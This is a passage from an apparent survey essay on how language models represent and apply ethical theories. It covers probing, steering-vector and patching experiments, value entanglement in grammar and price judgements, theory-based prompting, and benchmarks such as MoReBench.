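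The setting of a story can mislead a probe as well. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's activity on 54 moral prompts. Fifteen were trolley problems that varied the means of diverting the trolley, from a lever to a software command or a military order. Another 16 kept the lever and varied the people's religion, nationality, age or other traits. A tool called Transluce ranked individual neurons by how strongly they responded and gave an AI-written description of each. The researchers then marked the descriptions that contained ethical terms.

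About 5% of the listed neurons had ethical descriptions, whatever the type of prompt. In the trolley problems, the first such neuron was typically third on the list, compared with ninth for the other prompts. Neurons whose descriptions matched details of the setting also ranked near the top. These included a neuron described as "Override" when the trolley had a software override, and often one associated with pulling levers when every prompt mentioned a lever. When the prompt asked the model to rank the moral foundations, the first neuron with an ethical description was 78th, though that task involves plenty of moral vocabulary.

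Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary may determine which features rank highest, and that the model then reaches its answer within the frame those features set. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't intervene on any neurons. The lever neuron may simply respond to the word "lever", and medical or legal features may be a proper part of reasoning about a medical or legal dilemma. The list combines activity from the prompt and the model's answer, so a neuron with an ethical description may reflect moral words that the model wrote.

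The ranking result is fragile too. Reclassifying one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and utilitarianism, would move the typical first position in the trolley problems from third to sixth or seventh. Without non-moral prompts for comparison, it is also unclear whether 5% is a large share. The best-supported lesson for probing is that a scenario's setting is prominent in the model's activity. If the deontological examples are mostly about offices and the consequentialist ones about hospitals, a probe may learn to distinguish the settings instead of the theories.

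### Theories that share activations

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct statements written from the viewpoint of people with particular beliefs. Five of the viewpoints concerned ethics: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, cultural relativism and moral nihilism. For each one, they compared statements that fitted the viewpoint with statements that didn't, then searched the 4,096 numbers in the last layer's hidden state for those that differed most between the two groups.

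All five ethical viewpoints shared 719 of these numbers, or 17.6% of the total. Four political viewpoints shared 386, and five personality traits shared 312. Each ethical viewpoint had only 15 to 57 unique numbers, compared with 84 to 227 for each political viewpoint. Cintas and colleagues conclude that political views have more distinct locations in the model, whereas ethical views tend to share the same activations.

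The theories may still be separable despite this overlap. Suppose that deontological statements move two of the numbers by (1, 1) and utilitarian statements move them by (1, −1). Both kinds of statement change both numbers, so the overlap is complete, but the two directions are at right angles and a linear probe could separate them easily. The shared numbers may reflect what the viewpoints have in common, such as talk of right and wrong, which moral nihilists also use when they deny that anything is right or wrong.

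One method for separating each ethical viewpoint from the other four gave uneven results. When it selected statements as utilitarian, it was right 93% of the time, but it found only half of the utilitarian statements. It found 66% of the deontological statements, but only 44% of its selections for that viewpoint were correct. A trained probe might do better than this method, which searches for unusual activations. A language model wrote the statements and their labels, so the statements for each viewpoint probably contain stock phrases.

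### What a convincing probe study would need

A study could separate theories from topics by telling the same story in several versions. In the hospital case, the staff might have promised the daughter either to keep her ward private or to tell her father where she is. Whichever they promised, a visit from him might either upset her or do her good.

| | A visit would upset her | A visit would do her good |
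|---|---|---|
| Promise to keep the ward private | Both favour silence | The promise favours silence, the outcome favours telling |
| Promise to tell her father | The promise favours telling, the outcome favours silence | Both favour telling |

The people and the place are the same in all four versions, so a probe can't use them to find the answer. The two versions in which the promise and the outcome conflict are the most useful, because a probe for deontological verdicts should follow the promise and a probe for consequentialist verdicts should follow the outcome. In the other two versions the two theories agree, so a probe that detected only the model's overall approval of silence could be mistaken for either.

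The wording would have to vary as well. Some versions should describe a promise without using "promise", "duty" or "must", and others should use those words in morally irrelevant details. Researchers would then test the probe on new phrasings and on stories set outside hospitals, and compare it with word counts and a keyword detector on the same examples. They would need hundreds of test examples, since a real but modest advantage could easily go unnoticed with 32.

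Even a probe that passed might have found only a representation of promises. To check for something more general, researchers could train the probe on promises and test it on other deontological constraints, such as those against lying or using a person merely as a means. Success would suggest that the model represents what these constraints have in common, which is much closer to a theory. Shi's ten pairs include cases in which a rule and an outcome support different answers, but each question names the consideration the model should apply. A harder test would include both considerations in the story without indicating which one matters.

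## Changing the representations to see what they do

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the model's answer depends only on the first. The states (2, 1) and (2, −1) then lead to the same answer, but a probe that reads the second number can tell them apart. So even if the probes Xu and colleagues trained on ETHICS had detected only ethical theory, they couldn't have shown that the theory affects what a model says.

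Researchers test for use by changing a hidden state and seeing whether the output changes. They can add a direction, as in steering, or remove one. If u is a direction of length 1, removing it from a hidden state h gives

h′ = h − (h · u)u

For h = (2, 1) and u = (0, 1), the dot product is 1, so h′ is (2, 0). In the example above, the answer would stay the same, which is evidence that the model doesn't use the second number. Researchers can also copy a hidden state from one prompt into another, a method called patching.

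### Framing that a base model doesn't act on

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), found what looks like a real case of unused information. They took 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, by measuring the gap between each model's raw scores for answering "Yes" and "No" when judging the action.

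At the best layer, a probe could distinguish sympathetic from condemning versions 92% of the time in the base model and 97% in the tuned one. In the tuned model, the sympathetic version raised the gap in favour of a "Yes" verdict by 12.18 on average, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by almost 200,000, but in the base model it raised the gap by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The framing direction pointed partly towards "Yes" in the tuned model, with a cosine of 0.31 at layer 25, compared with 0.04 in the base model.

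Patching confirmed that the tuned model uses this information. Konrad and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state at layer 20 from the run on a condemning version into the run on the sympathetic version. This moved the answer 89% of the way to the condemning version's answer. Copying in the other direction moved the answer 52% of the way to the sympathetic version's.

The claim about the base model is less certain. A base model has only learned to continue text, so its preference between "Yes" and "No" may be a poor measure of its judgement. When Alizadeh and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, asking it directly worked much less well than searching for a coherent set of labels. The base version of Gemma may also use the framing for something else, such as continuing a story in the same voice. The result therefore shows only that the model doesn't use the framing to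 answer this prompt. That is still enough to show that a probe can be over 90% accurate while the behaviour of interest doesn't change at all.

### An edit that changes which theory a model names

When an edit changes a model's answers, the edited states must affect those answers, but perhaps not because they represent the concept the researchers had in mind. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) edited three chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters to make them more utilitarian or more deontological. Attention heads bring information from other tokens into a layer, and the researchers looked for heads whose outputs predicted the labels in both the deontology and the utilitarianism parts of ETHICS. They also looked for units later in the same layer that pointed towards the word "deontology" or "utilitarianism" in the model's vocabulary. To make a model more utilitarian,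 they stopped those heads from influencing the units tied only to "deontology".

On 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat named utilitarianism instead of deontology in 61% of its answers. The utilitarian edit raised this share to 84%, and the deontological edit lowered it to 18%. For Vicuna-7B, the deontological edit lowered the share from 82% to 14%. The utilitarian edit was meant to raise Vicuna's share but lowered it from 82% to 60%.

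A second method allows finer control. It pushes the hidden state along a pair of directions just far enough to match a ratio the user has chosen. With a target of 70% utilitarian, Llama gave the utilitarian label an average probability of 72%. When Yuan and colleagues wrote the same ratio into the prompt instead, the average was 91%.

However, the probability only measures how the model completes the phrase "From a". An answer about the hospital receptionist could begin "From a utilitarian perspective" and then argue that she should keep a promise simply because she made it. The first method picks units by their connection to the theories' names, so it might well change the name without changing the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues report that human evaluation also supported their method, but their main results are based on counting names.

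### Comparing each vector with its rival

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Weilun Xu, who also led the probing study on ETHICS, and Zipeng Sun scored the reasoning itself. They tested whether a vector built for Kantian deontology makes a model's reasoning more Kantian or just increases its discussion of ethics. The usual control, a random vector, can't distinguish the two, because a vector that increases discussion of both duties and outcomes will still raise the Kantian score more than a random vector does. Their competing-target test instead uses a utilitarian vector, built in the same way, as the control.

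They used three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They gave each model 64 moral situations, asking neutrally for a decision and reasons, and then gave it the same situations again, asking it to apply a defined framework. They averaged the difference between the hidden states at the last token over the situations to get a vector for that framework. Two other ways of turning the differences into a vector gave almost the same directions. They added the vectors at layer 20 of 32 while the models answered eight new situations.

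Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both frameworks. For each framework, it gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the standard the answer used, how the answer applied that standard to the situation, and how well this supported the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. An answer earned nothing for merely naming a framework.

Xu and Sun define two quantities. The selectivity of an instruction or vector is the change it makes to its own framework's score minus the change it makes to the rival's score. Specificity compares the two vectors on one score:

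specificity for Kant = Kantian score with the Kantian vector − Kantian score with the utilitarian vector

Suppose an unsteered answer scores 0.50 for both frameworks. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.60 and the utilitarian score to 0.58, while the utilitarian vector raises both to 0.59. The Kantian vector's selectivity is only 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, although the vector looks useful if we compare only its Kantian score with the unsteered one. Specificity is 0.60 − 0.59 = 0.01 for Kant and 0.59 − 0.58 = 0.01 for utilitarianism, and the test reports the average of the two.

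A small measured difference could mean that the experiment was too imprecise to find a larger one. Xu and Sun therefore set a margin of 1/12, half a point on the scoring scale, and checked whether the upper end of the statistical uncertainty also lay below it. It did for all six combinations of method and positive dose in every model, and the highest upper bound was 0.05. By contrast, naming a framework in the prompt had a selectivity of 0.74 in Llama, 0.93 in OLMo and 0.98 in Qwen, and adding a definition changed these numbers little.

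In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo's answer scored 0.83 on both frameworks. Asking for Kantian reasoning changed the scores to 1.00 for Kant and 0.00 for utilitarianism, while steering with either vector left both at 0.83. At the larger dose, the two vectors produced the same answer word for word in 5% of cases in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 31% in Qwen. Identical answers can't differ in their reasoning, so this part of the evidence doesn't depend on the scoring model.

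The word "interchangeable" makes this result sound a little stronger than it is, because the vectors did very little in the main experiment. The largest dose was between a sixth and a half of the length of the average difference that the framework instruction makes. In 14 of the 15 combinations that Xu and Sun checked, the total change in the two scores was below 1/12. Vectors that barely change the scores will also barely differ in their effects, so the later experiments with larger doses are the more demanding test.

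The main experiment shows how easily steering can look successful. On four situations used during development, three vectors met the usual standards for a useful steering vector, and each raised the score for its own framework by 0.09 or 0.10. On eight new situations, all three slightly lowered that score.

### What the two vectors have in common

Any two vectors can be split into what they share and how they differ:

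v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

Here v_K is the Kantian vector, v_U is the utilitarian one, s is their average, and d is half their difference. For example, if v_K is (12, 3) and v_U is (12, −3), then s is (12, 0) and d is (0, 3). The squared length of v_K is 144 + 9 = 153, and d contributes 9 of that, or 5.9%. The cosine between the vectors is (144 − 9)/153, or 0.88.

These numbers are close to the ones Xu and Sun found. Their Kantian and utilitarian vectors had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, and the component along d made up only 5–8% of the squared length. In the example, adding v_K moves the hidden state 12 units in the shared direction and 3 units along d towards the Kantian side, while adding v_U moves it the same 12 units and 3 units the other way along d. If only movement along d affected which theory the model applied, adding v_K would have about a quarter of the effect of an equally long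 push along d, because 3 is about a quarter of v_K's length.

The shared part seems to represent a request to apply some framework. It was similar in direction to the vector for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework, and less similar to the vector for adding a non-moral paragraph as long as the definitions. Vectors for virtue ethics and two theories based on agreements between people also contained the shared part. Vectors for taking an economic or a legal perspective contained much of it too, so the request isn't specific to ethics.

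A small d could still matter, since the later layers might be very sensitive to it. Xu and Sun tested this by steering along the difference alone. At its natural length, the difference recovered about a tenth of the selectivity of prompting. A random direction as long as the framework vectors did equally well, because steering at that length tends to lower the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Stronger steering along the difference recovered between a quarter and four tenths before the answers became too incoherent or inaccurate, compared with at most an eighth for a random direction. The difference between the frameworks therefore has some effect of its own, but it shows only under strong steering.

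Copying the prompted state of the same situation did no better, so the problem isn't that a vector averaged over many situations misses the details of a new one. Xu and Sun also replaced the last prompt token's state at every layer with its state under a framework instruction. The model then gave the same next-word probabilities as with the instruction, but the full answer recovered at most a tenth of prompting's selectivity. This is probably because a prompted model keeps attending to the instruction as it writes, while the patched model has no instruction in its prompt and a single token's state can't replace it.

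### The tone control

To check whether every vector would fail the test, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way. The cosine between the two was only 0.2 to 0.5. If they were equally long, the part that differs between them would make up 25–40% of their squared length, several times the share for the framework vectors.

The table gives the selectivity of the instructions and the average specificity of the vectors. A vector at natural length is as long as the average change its instruction makes to the hidden state.

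| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework instruction, with definition | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Framework vectors, natural length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Framework vectors, twice natural length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tone instruction | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors, natural length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tone vectors, twice natural length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

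At twice the natural length, the tone vectors passed the margin of 1/12 (0.083) in every model, and each moved the answers towards its own tone. The framework vectors passed it only in OLMo. Even there, both lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian vector by more, so the utilitarian vector did not move answers towards its own framework. The answers also lost some quality. Small doses do not explain the framework vectors' weaker results, since the tone vectors were scaled in the same way.

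Xu and Sun used only eight situations in the main comparison, but they repeated it on two further sets of eight and sixteen. Over all 32 situations, the upper bound on specificity was at most 0.035. The scoring is a bigger weakness, because no people rated the answers. A second scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, put every configuration it scored in the main experiment in the same category as the first had, but the two models' Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. Their utilitarian scores agreed much better. The large effect of instructions makes it unlikely that the scores are meaningless, but that much disagreement could hide a small Kantian effect. All three tested models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might separate the theories better.

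This result doesn't directly contradict Yuan and colleagues' result, because they used directions that contrast the two frameworks, edited several layers and tested other models. Xu and Sun found that a contrasting direction at one layer has a modest effect at high doses, but they did not test blocking selected units. Comparing the results directly would require scoring the reasoning in answers from Yuan and colleagues' edited models. Shi's steering along the direction from rule to consequence questions needs the same kind of control, since Shi compared it with random directions.

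### Different directions with the same effect

Two directions can be far apart and still have the same effect on a model's verdict. Suppose the verdict depends only on the first number in the model's hidden state. The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine of 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees, and a probe could easily tell them apart. But adding either one raises the first number by 0.8, so both change the verdict in the same way.

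*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports this pattern for six moral systems in 13 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own direction, but all the directions lay in one subspace of a few dimensions that the models use when they endorse or reject something. When the researchers intervened, one system's direction could substitute for another's, though not equally well for every system. As Xu and Sun describe it, a workshop paper on eleven models by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan seems to report the same finding. That paper used directions that contrast one framework with another, so substitution is not limited to directions that contrast a framework with a neutral instruction.

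The conference paper connects what the directions share with endorsement, while Xu and Sun think that in their experiments it is mostly a request to apply a framework. A stronger signal of endorsement should make a model approve of more acts, whereas a stronger request for a framework should make it give more theoretical reasons for whatever it decides. Xu and Sun deliberately left the verdict out of their scores, so the scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

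The subspace was present in the base models. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, reshaped it more than later training on people's preferences did. This fits the results for Gemma, where pretraining provided the information and later training changed how the model used it. It also suggests that anyone who wants to change how a model uses moral directions should look first at the example answers it learns from.

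### Moral value in judgements of grammar and price

If moral directions partly represent approval in general, they might also affect judgements that have nothing to do with morality. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very bad to very good. They wrote four versions of each, the worst with four or more grammatical errors, which gave 68 sentences. In a second set of 68, they mentioned an irrelevant object at one of four prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

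People's average morality and grammar ratings for the 68 sentences were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. The model gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

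Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and grammatical errors had no noticeable effect on them. Its grammar ratings, however, reflected both grammar and morality. The table shows how closely some models' ratings followed what they should have measured and how closely they followed people's moral ratings.

| Model | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and actual price | Price ratings and people's moral ratings |
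|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The closed models did not show the grammar effect, and neither did the open model Qwen3 32B. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen2.5 72B did show the effect. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that training matters more than size.

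The price effect was more widespread but is harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues asked the models to rate the economic value of each sentence, from close to nothing to more than a million dollars. In a sentence where someone donates a kidney and notices a watch, a model could reasonably treat the kidney as the valuable thing. The researchers used retail prices as the correct answers, so they didn't give people the same task, and it's unclear how well people would have ignored the donation.

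Cho and colleagues then changed the moral direction, the difference between the averages for virtuous and harmful actions, inside three open models. Removing the direction once had no reliable effect, so they subtracted twice the component:

h′ = h − 2(h · u)u

Reversing the moral component instead of removing it changes the representation h = (2, 1) to (2, −1) when the moral direction is u = (0, 1). Doing this in the middle layers made grammar ratings more like people's. It also raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change. Moral information was therefore interfering with judgements of grammar and price.

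Reversing the direction may have helped because only part of the moral influence on the grammar ratings comes through u. Suppose a grammar rating is the true grammar score plus a fraction of the moral score. If all the moral influence came through u, removing u would correct the rating, and reversing u would make it wrong in the opposite way, with wicked sentences rated too highly. If only half came through u, removing u would leave half the error, and reversing u would cancel that remaining half. The moral ratings are also evidence of other routes. Reversing the direction lowered their correlation with people's ratings from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of scenarios, but the correlation should have become strongly negative if the ratings depended on u alone. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly.

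### What these edits leave open

The steering results partly support the view that text is enough. Naming Kantian or utilitarian ethics in the prompt, without defining either, separated the models' reasons almost completely, so the models must have already learned what counts as a reason in each theory. But they had all been instruction-tuned, so they may not have learned this from pretraining alone.

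The results give less support to the idea that each moral concept has its own direction that researchers can find and use. This matters for the moral foundations too. Yu and colleagues raised each foundation's score by steering along its direction, but a competing-target test would also check whether the loyalty vector raises the care score as much as it raises the loyalty score. Loyalty and authority were so close in their models that those two vectors might well be interchangeable.

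The models could already apply the theories once a few words specified which one to use. Aijaz and colleagues could point out that someone has to supply those words, because an unprompted model mixes its reasons, as OLMo did in the cheating case. But that is weak support for adding theory scores to every case. A pluralist may even want the mixture, since people often refuse to falsify evidence both because it is dishonest and because an innocent student could suffer.

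None of these experiments shows that models lack separate representations of the theories, because subtracting average hidden states can miss a distinction that is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose Kantian answers have the hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while utilitarian answers have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction. But multiplying the two numbers in each state gives 1 for every Kantian answer and −1 for every utilitarian one, and later layers of a network can compute something close to this product.

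A linear code can also be spread over too many directions for a single vector to capture. In *Shingeki no Features*, a smaller analysis of moral framing in Gemma 3 4B, probes detected the framing with 80% accuracy after controls for writing style, but steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference in judgement. Konrad and colleagues did better with four directions together. At layer 20 of the tuned model, they removed any overlap between these directions and the direction from "No" to "Yes", then deleted the rest from the hidden states. This reduced the effect of framing on the verdict by 82%, compared with at most 23% for any of 20 random sets of four directions.

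The theories might likewise occupy several dimensions, or depend on the hidden states of many tokens at once. Xu and Sun suggest that an edit would have to supply what the instruction's tokens supply. Prefix tuning, which trains a short series of artificial states that the model attends to as it writes, would be one way to do this. If prefixes trained for Kant and for utilitarianism passed the competing-target test, the failure of the single vectors would be more informative about the editing method than about what the models represent.

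## Supplying the theory as instructions or rules

In Xu and Sun's experiments, models gave distinguishable reasons when prompts named Kantian or utilitarian ethics, but not when steering vectors were used instead. Models can therefore follow an instruction to apply a theory. It's less clear that the instruction improves their moral reasoning, because a model can mention duties more often without getting better at working out which duties apply. If particularists are right that no code captures moral judgement, a program that applies written rules will also keep encountering exceptions.

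### Prompts that state a theory

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoralCoT, a prompting method that uses cognitive science theories of how people make moral judgements. In these early experiments, on models that are now old, MoralCoT predicted people's judgements better than seven existing language models, with an F1 score 6.2% higher. Jin and colleagues concluded that modelling human reasoning might be necessary to capture the flexibility of human moral judgement. This is progress on predicting what people will say, which Kierans and colleagues call the value problem, but it doesn't show that a model can derive a verdict from an ethical theory.

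Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) wrote *Rethinking Machine Ethics* in response to the criticism that models trained on crowd workers' verdicts overgeneralise the views of a limited group of people. Their prompts explained a moral theory and asked the model to judge by it. Given these instructions, models could follow deontology and utilitarianism, and their classifications became more accurate. According to Huang and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) similarly found that prompts setting out values or ethical theories made the answers of twelve open models more accurate and more coherent.

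A prompt of this kind often tells the model both to reason in an orderly way and to use a particular theory. Huang and colleagues varied these two instructions separately. Six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, judged 100 cases, either in four set steps or in a free-form answer. In each format, the models either could draw on any ethical framework or had to use one named in the prompt. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the benchmarks' labels.

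| | Any framework | One fixed framework |
|---|---|---|
| Four set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Working in steps added seven points, but only when the models could choose their own frameworks. Some of the benefit that other researchers credit to theory may therefore come from the steps.

The experiment doesn't show that theories make judgement worse. The fixed-framework figures are averages over five frameworks, some of which suit everyday cases badly, and the best single framework might do as well as free choice. The labels also reflect ordinary moral opinion, so a model that applied Kant's theory perfectly would lose marks wherever the theory conflicts with that opinion.

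### Several theories in one answer

When models are not told which theory to use, they mix several. Huang and colleagues collected 3,596 answers from GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each answer identified the moral issue, considered intentions and context, looked at the case from several perspectives and then reached a judgement. As in their probing work, they had another model divide 100 points among five theories at each step. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same leading theory throughout.

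The models were steadier than if they had picked one of the three theories at random at each step, which would change the leading theory two-thirds of the time and keep it throughout in about 4% of answers. Many of the changes may also have been small, since the leading theory typically had about 35 points. If one step gave deontology 35 and utilitarianism 30, and the next reversed those scores, that would count as a complete switch.

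The instructions probably caused some of the switching, too. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that "multiple perspectives" may lead models to compare costs and benefits. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway and colleagues (2025) sorted models' reasoning into 16 kinds of rationale and found that it leaned towards deontology. The theory a model seems to favour may depend a good deal on the task.

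It's hard to say whether the switches are good deliberation or confusion, because the scoring model and human checkers disagreed so much. The scoring model rated how well each answer justified its switches, and the average was about 0.19 out of 1. Answers with no switch automatically received a 1 and account for nearly all of that average, so the scoring model rated almost no switch as justified. People who checked a sample endorsed the switches in 94.4% of 90 judgements.

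Switching was only weakly related to accuracy. Answers that never switched were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for answers that switched at every step. GPT-5's answers were 6.7 points more accurate when they never switched, while Llama's were 2.2 points less accurate. Some cases may be easier, making both a consistent argument and a correct verdict more likely.

The models seemed less likely to change their position when their original answer had kept to one theory. Huang and colleagues challenged 40 answers from the two open models, each in three ways. The models changed or modified their position in 88% of the challenges when the original answer had switched theories and in 68% when it hadn't. The difference was largest when the challenge redescribed the case in terms of consequences (80% against 40%). The size of these differences is uncertain because there were only 20 answers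 of each kind. An appeal to authority changed the models' position in at least 95% of cases, whichever kind of answer they had given, so they weren't holding firmly to any theory.

### Grading the argument

Agreement with a verdict doesn't show whether a model argued well, so *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades the argument. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, some students have come to depend on an AI chess tutor. An answer earns credit for pointing out that students who stop thinking for themselves will play worse in tournaments.

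Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, with a minus sign if it describes something a good answer should avoid. The score is the share of the total weight that an answer earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones. If the weights are +3, +2 and −3, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third earns 6 out of 8, or 75%. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and its decisions matched an expert's about as well as a second expert's did.

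A separate set of 150 dilemmas covers five theories, with 30 dilemmas for each. The prompt names the theory, and the experts wrote the criteria by reasoning only within it. Two of the theories base morality on agreement. Under Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, moral principles are those nobody could reasonably reject, and under David Gauthier's contractarianism, moral rules are those self-interested people would accept in a bargain. These are the final-answer scores for four of the 14 models, all from 2025, and the average for all 14.

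| Model | Contractarianism | Contractualism | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.1 | 75.5 | 81.8 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55.6 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 63.6 | 73.2 |
| Average of 14 models | 68.8 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 77.4 |

A model that only repeated a theory's vocabulary would be unlikely to score this well, since the criteria depend on the details of each case. Scores were highest for deontology and utilitarianism. Chiu and colleagues suggest that academic writing covers these theories more, or that training on people's preferences indirectly favours them. But each theory had its own criteria, so the contractarian ones may just have been harder to meet.

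Chiu and colleagues drew their main conclusions from thinking traces, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For virtue ethics, the gap between the best and worst models was 46.8 points in the traces, compared with 14.9 points in the final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 for virtue ethics in its traces and 74.6 in its final answers. Companies with closed models generally release summaries of the traces, so a low score may reflect a brief summary.

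This part of the benchmark measures how well models follow an instruction to use a theory. It doesn't test them on the same dilemmas and criteria without that instruction, so it can't show how much the instruction adds.

On the full benchmark, the same models' final answers averaged 72.3. Two groups of experts averaged 53 and 55 when Chiu and colleagues asked them to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the cases. The models wrote considerably more, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion, but their average still hardly suggests that they reason worse than philosophers.

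Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute much of the shortfall to the criteria. The experts had been told that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the criteria for the 500 public dilemmas as breaking this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score for 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 73.0 to 90.2 and GPT-5.4 from 70.2 to 89.9.

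Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, went from 69.7 to 89.0. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but it could equally mean that the rewritten criteria are too easy. Gemma passed more of the changed criteria than Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, so those criteria don't measure much of the difference in ability between the two.

In a more informative experiment, they gave models the experts' own task of listing criteria for a good answer. The lists from three frontier models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 went from 54% with its answers to 81% with its lists. Models seem to have learned many considerations that they leave out of an answer unless someone asks for a list. If so, a prompt can improve an answer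 by drawing out these considerations, without supplying any theory.

In 100 cases they had picked to favour the experts, Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the experts raised. The models raised 2.26 times as many of these points as the experts did. But about 59% of the models' extra points were about balance, practical wisdom or uncertainty, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Among points about consequences, duties, rights and roles, the models had 1,448 extra and the experts 1,330. Most of the models' advantage was therefore in general advice about how to reason, which would fit almost any dilemma.

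### Contradictions within one theory

Someone who holds a theory should apply it consistently when a question is reworded. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested for this consistency in three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). They wrote four scenarios and asked nine questions about each, three each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The questions never named the theory.

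With help from Gemini, they translated each answer into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory and permitted. For each scenario and theory, they then compared the three answers in pairs, looking for contradictions.

The headline failure rate of 78% comes from a single scenario under a single theory, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Counting the pairs in the published tables gives much lower overall rates:

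| Theory | Conflicting pairs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 | 8% |

In the scenario behind the 78%, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. One question objects that the lie breaks a universal duty to tell the truth. Another objects that telling her the truth would put a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Llama's answer to each was roughly that it depends. Nokhiz and colleagues translated the two conclusions as

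M ↔ B and M ↔ O(W ∧ E)

M means that the choice is morally correct, B that the decision rests on motives and consequences, and O(W ∧ E) that one ought to weigh honesty against harm and consider long-term effects. Together these imply B ↔ O(W ∧ E). Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because it equates a description with an obligation. The equivalence may be odd, but it isn't a contradiction, since all three statements can be true at once. M also seems to refer to lying in the first answer and to telling the truth in the second.

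Another of their examples has a similar problem. A library manager must decide whether to favour busy branches or share money with small ones. Llama called sharing the money with small branches "morally justifiable", and in another answer said that favouring busy branches might be justifiable too. Both options can be permissible, so the two answers conflict only because the translation turned the first into an obligation.

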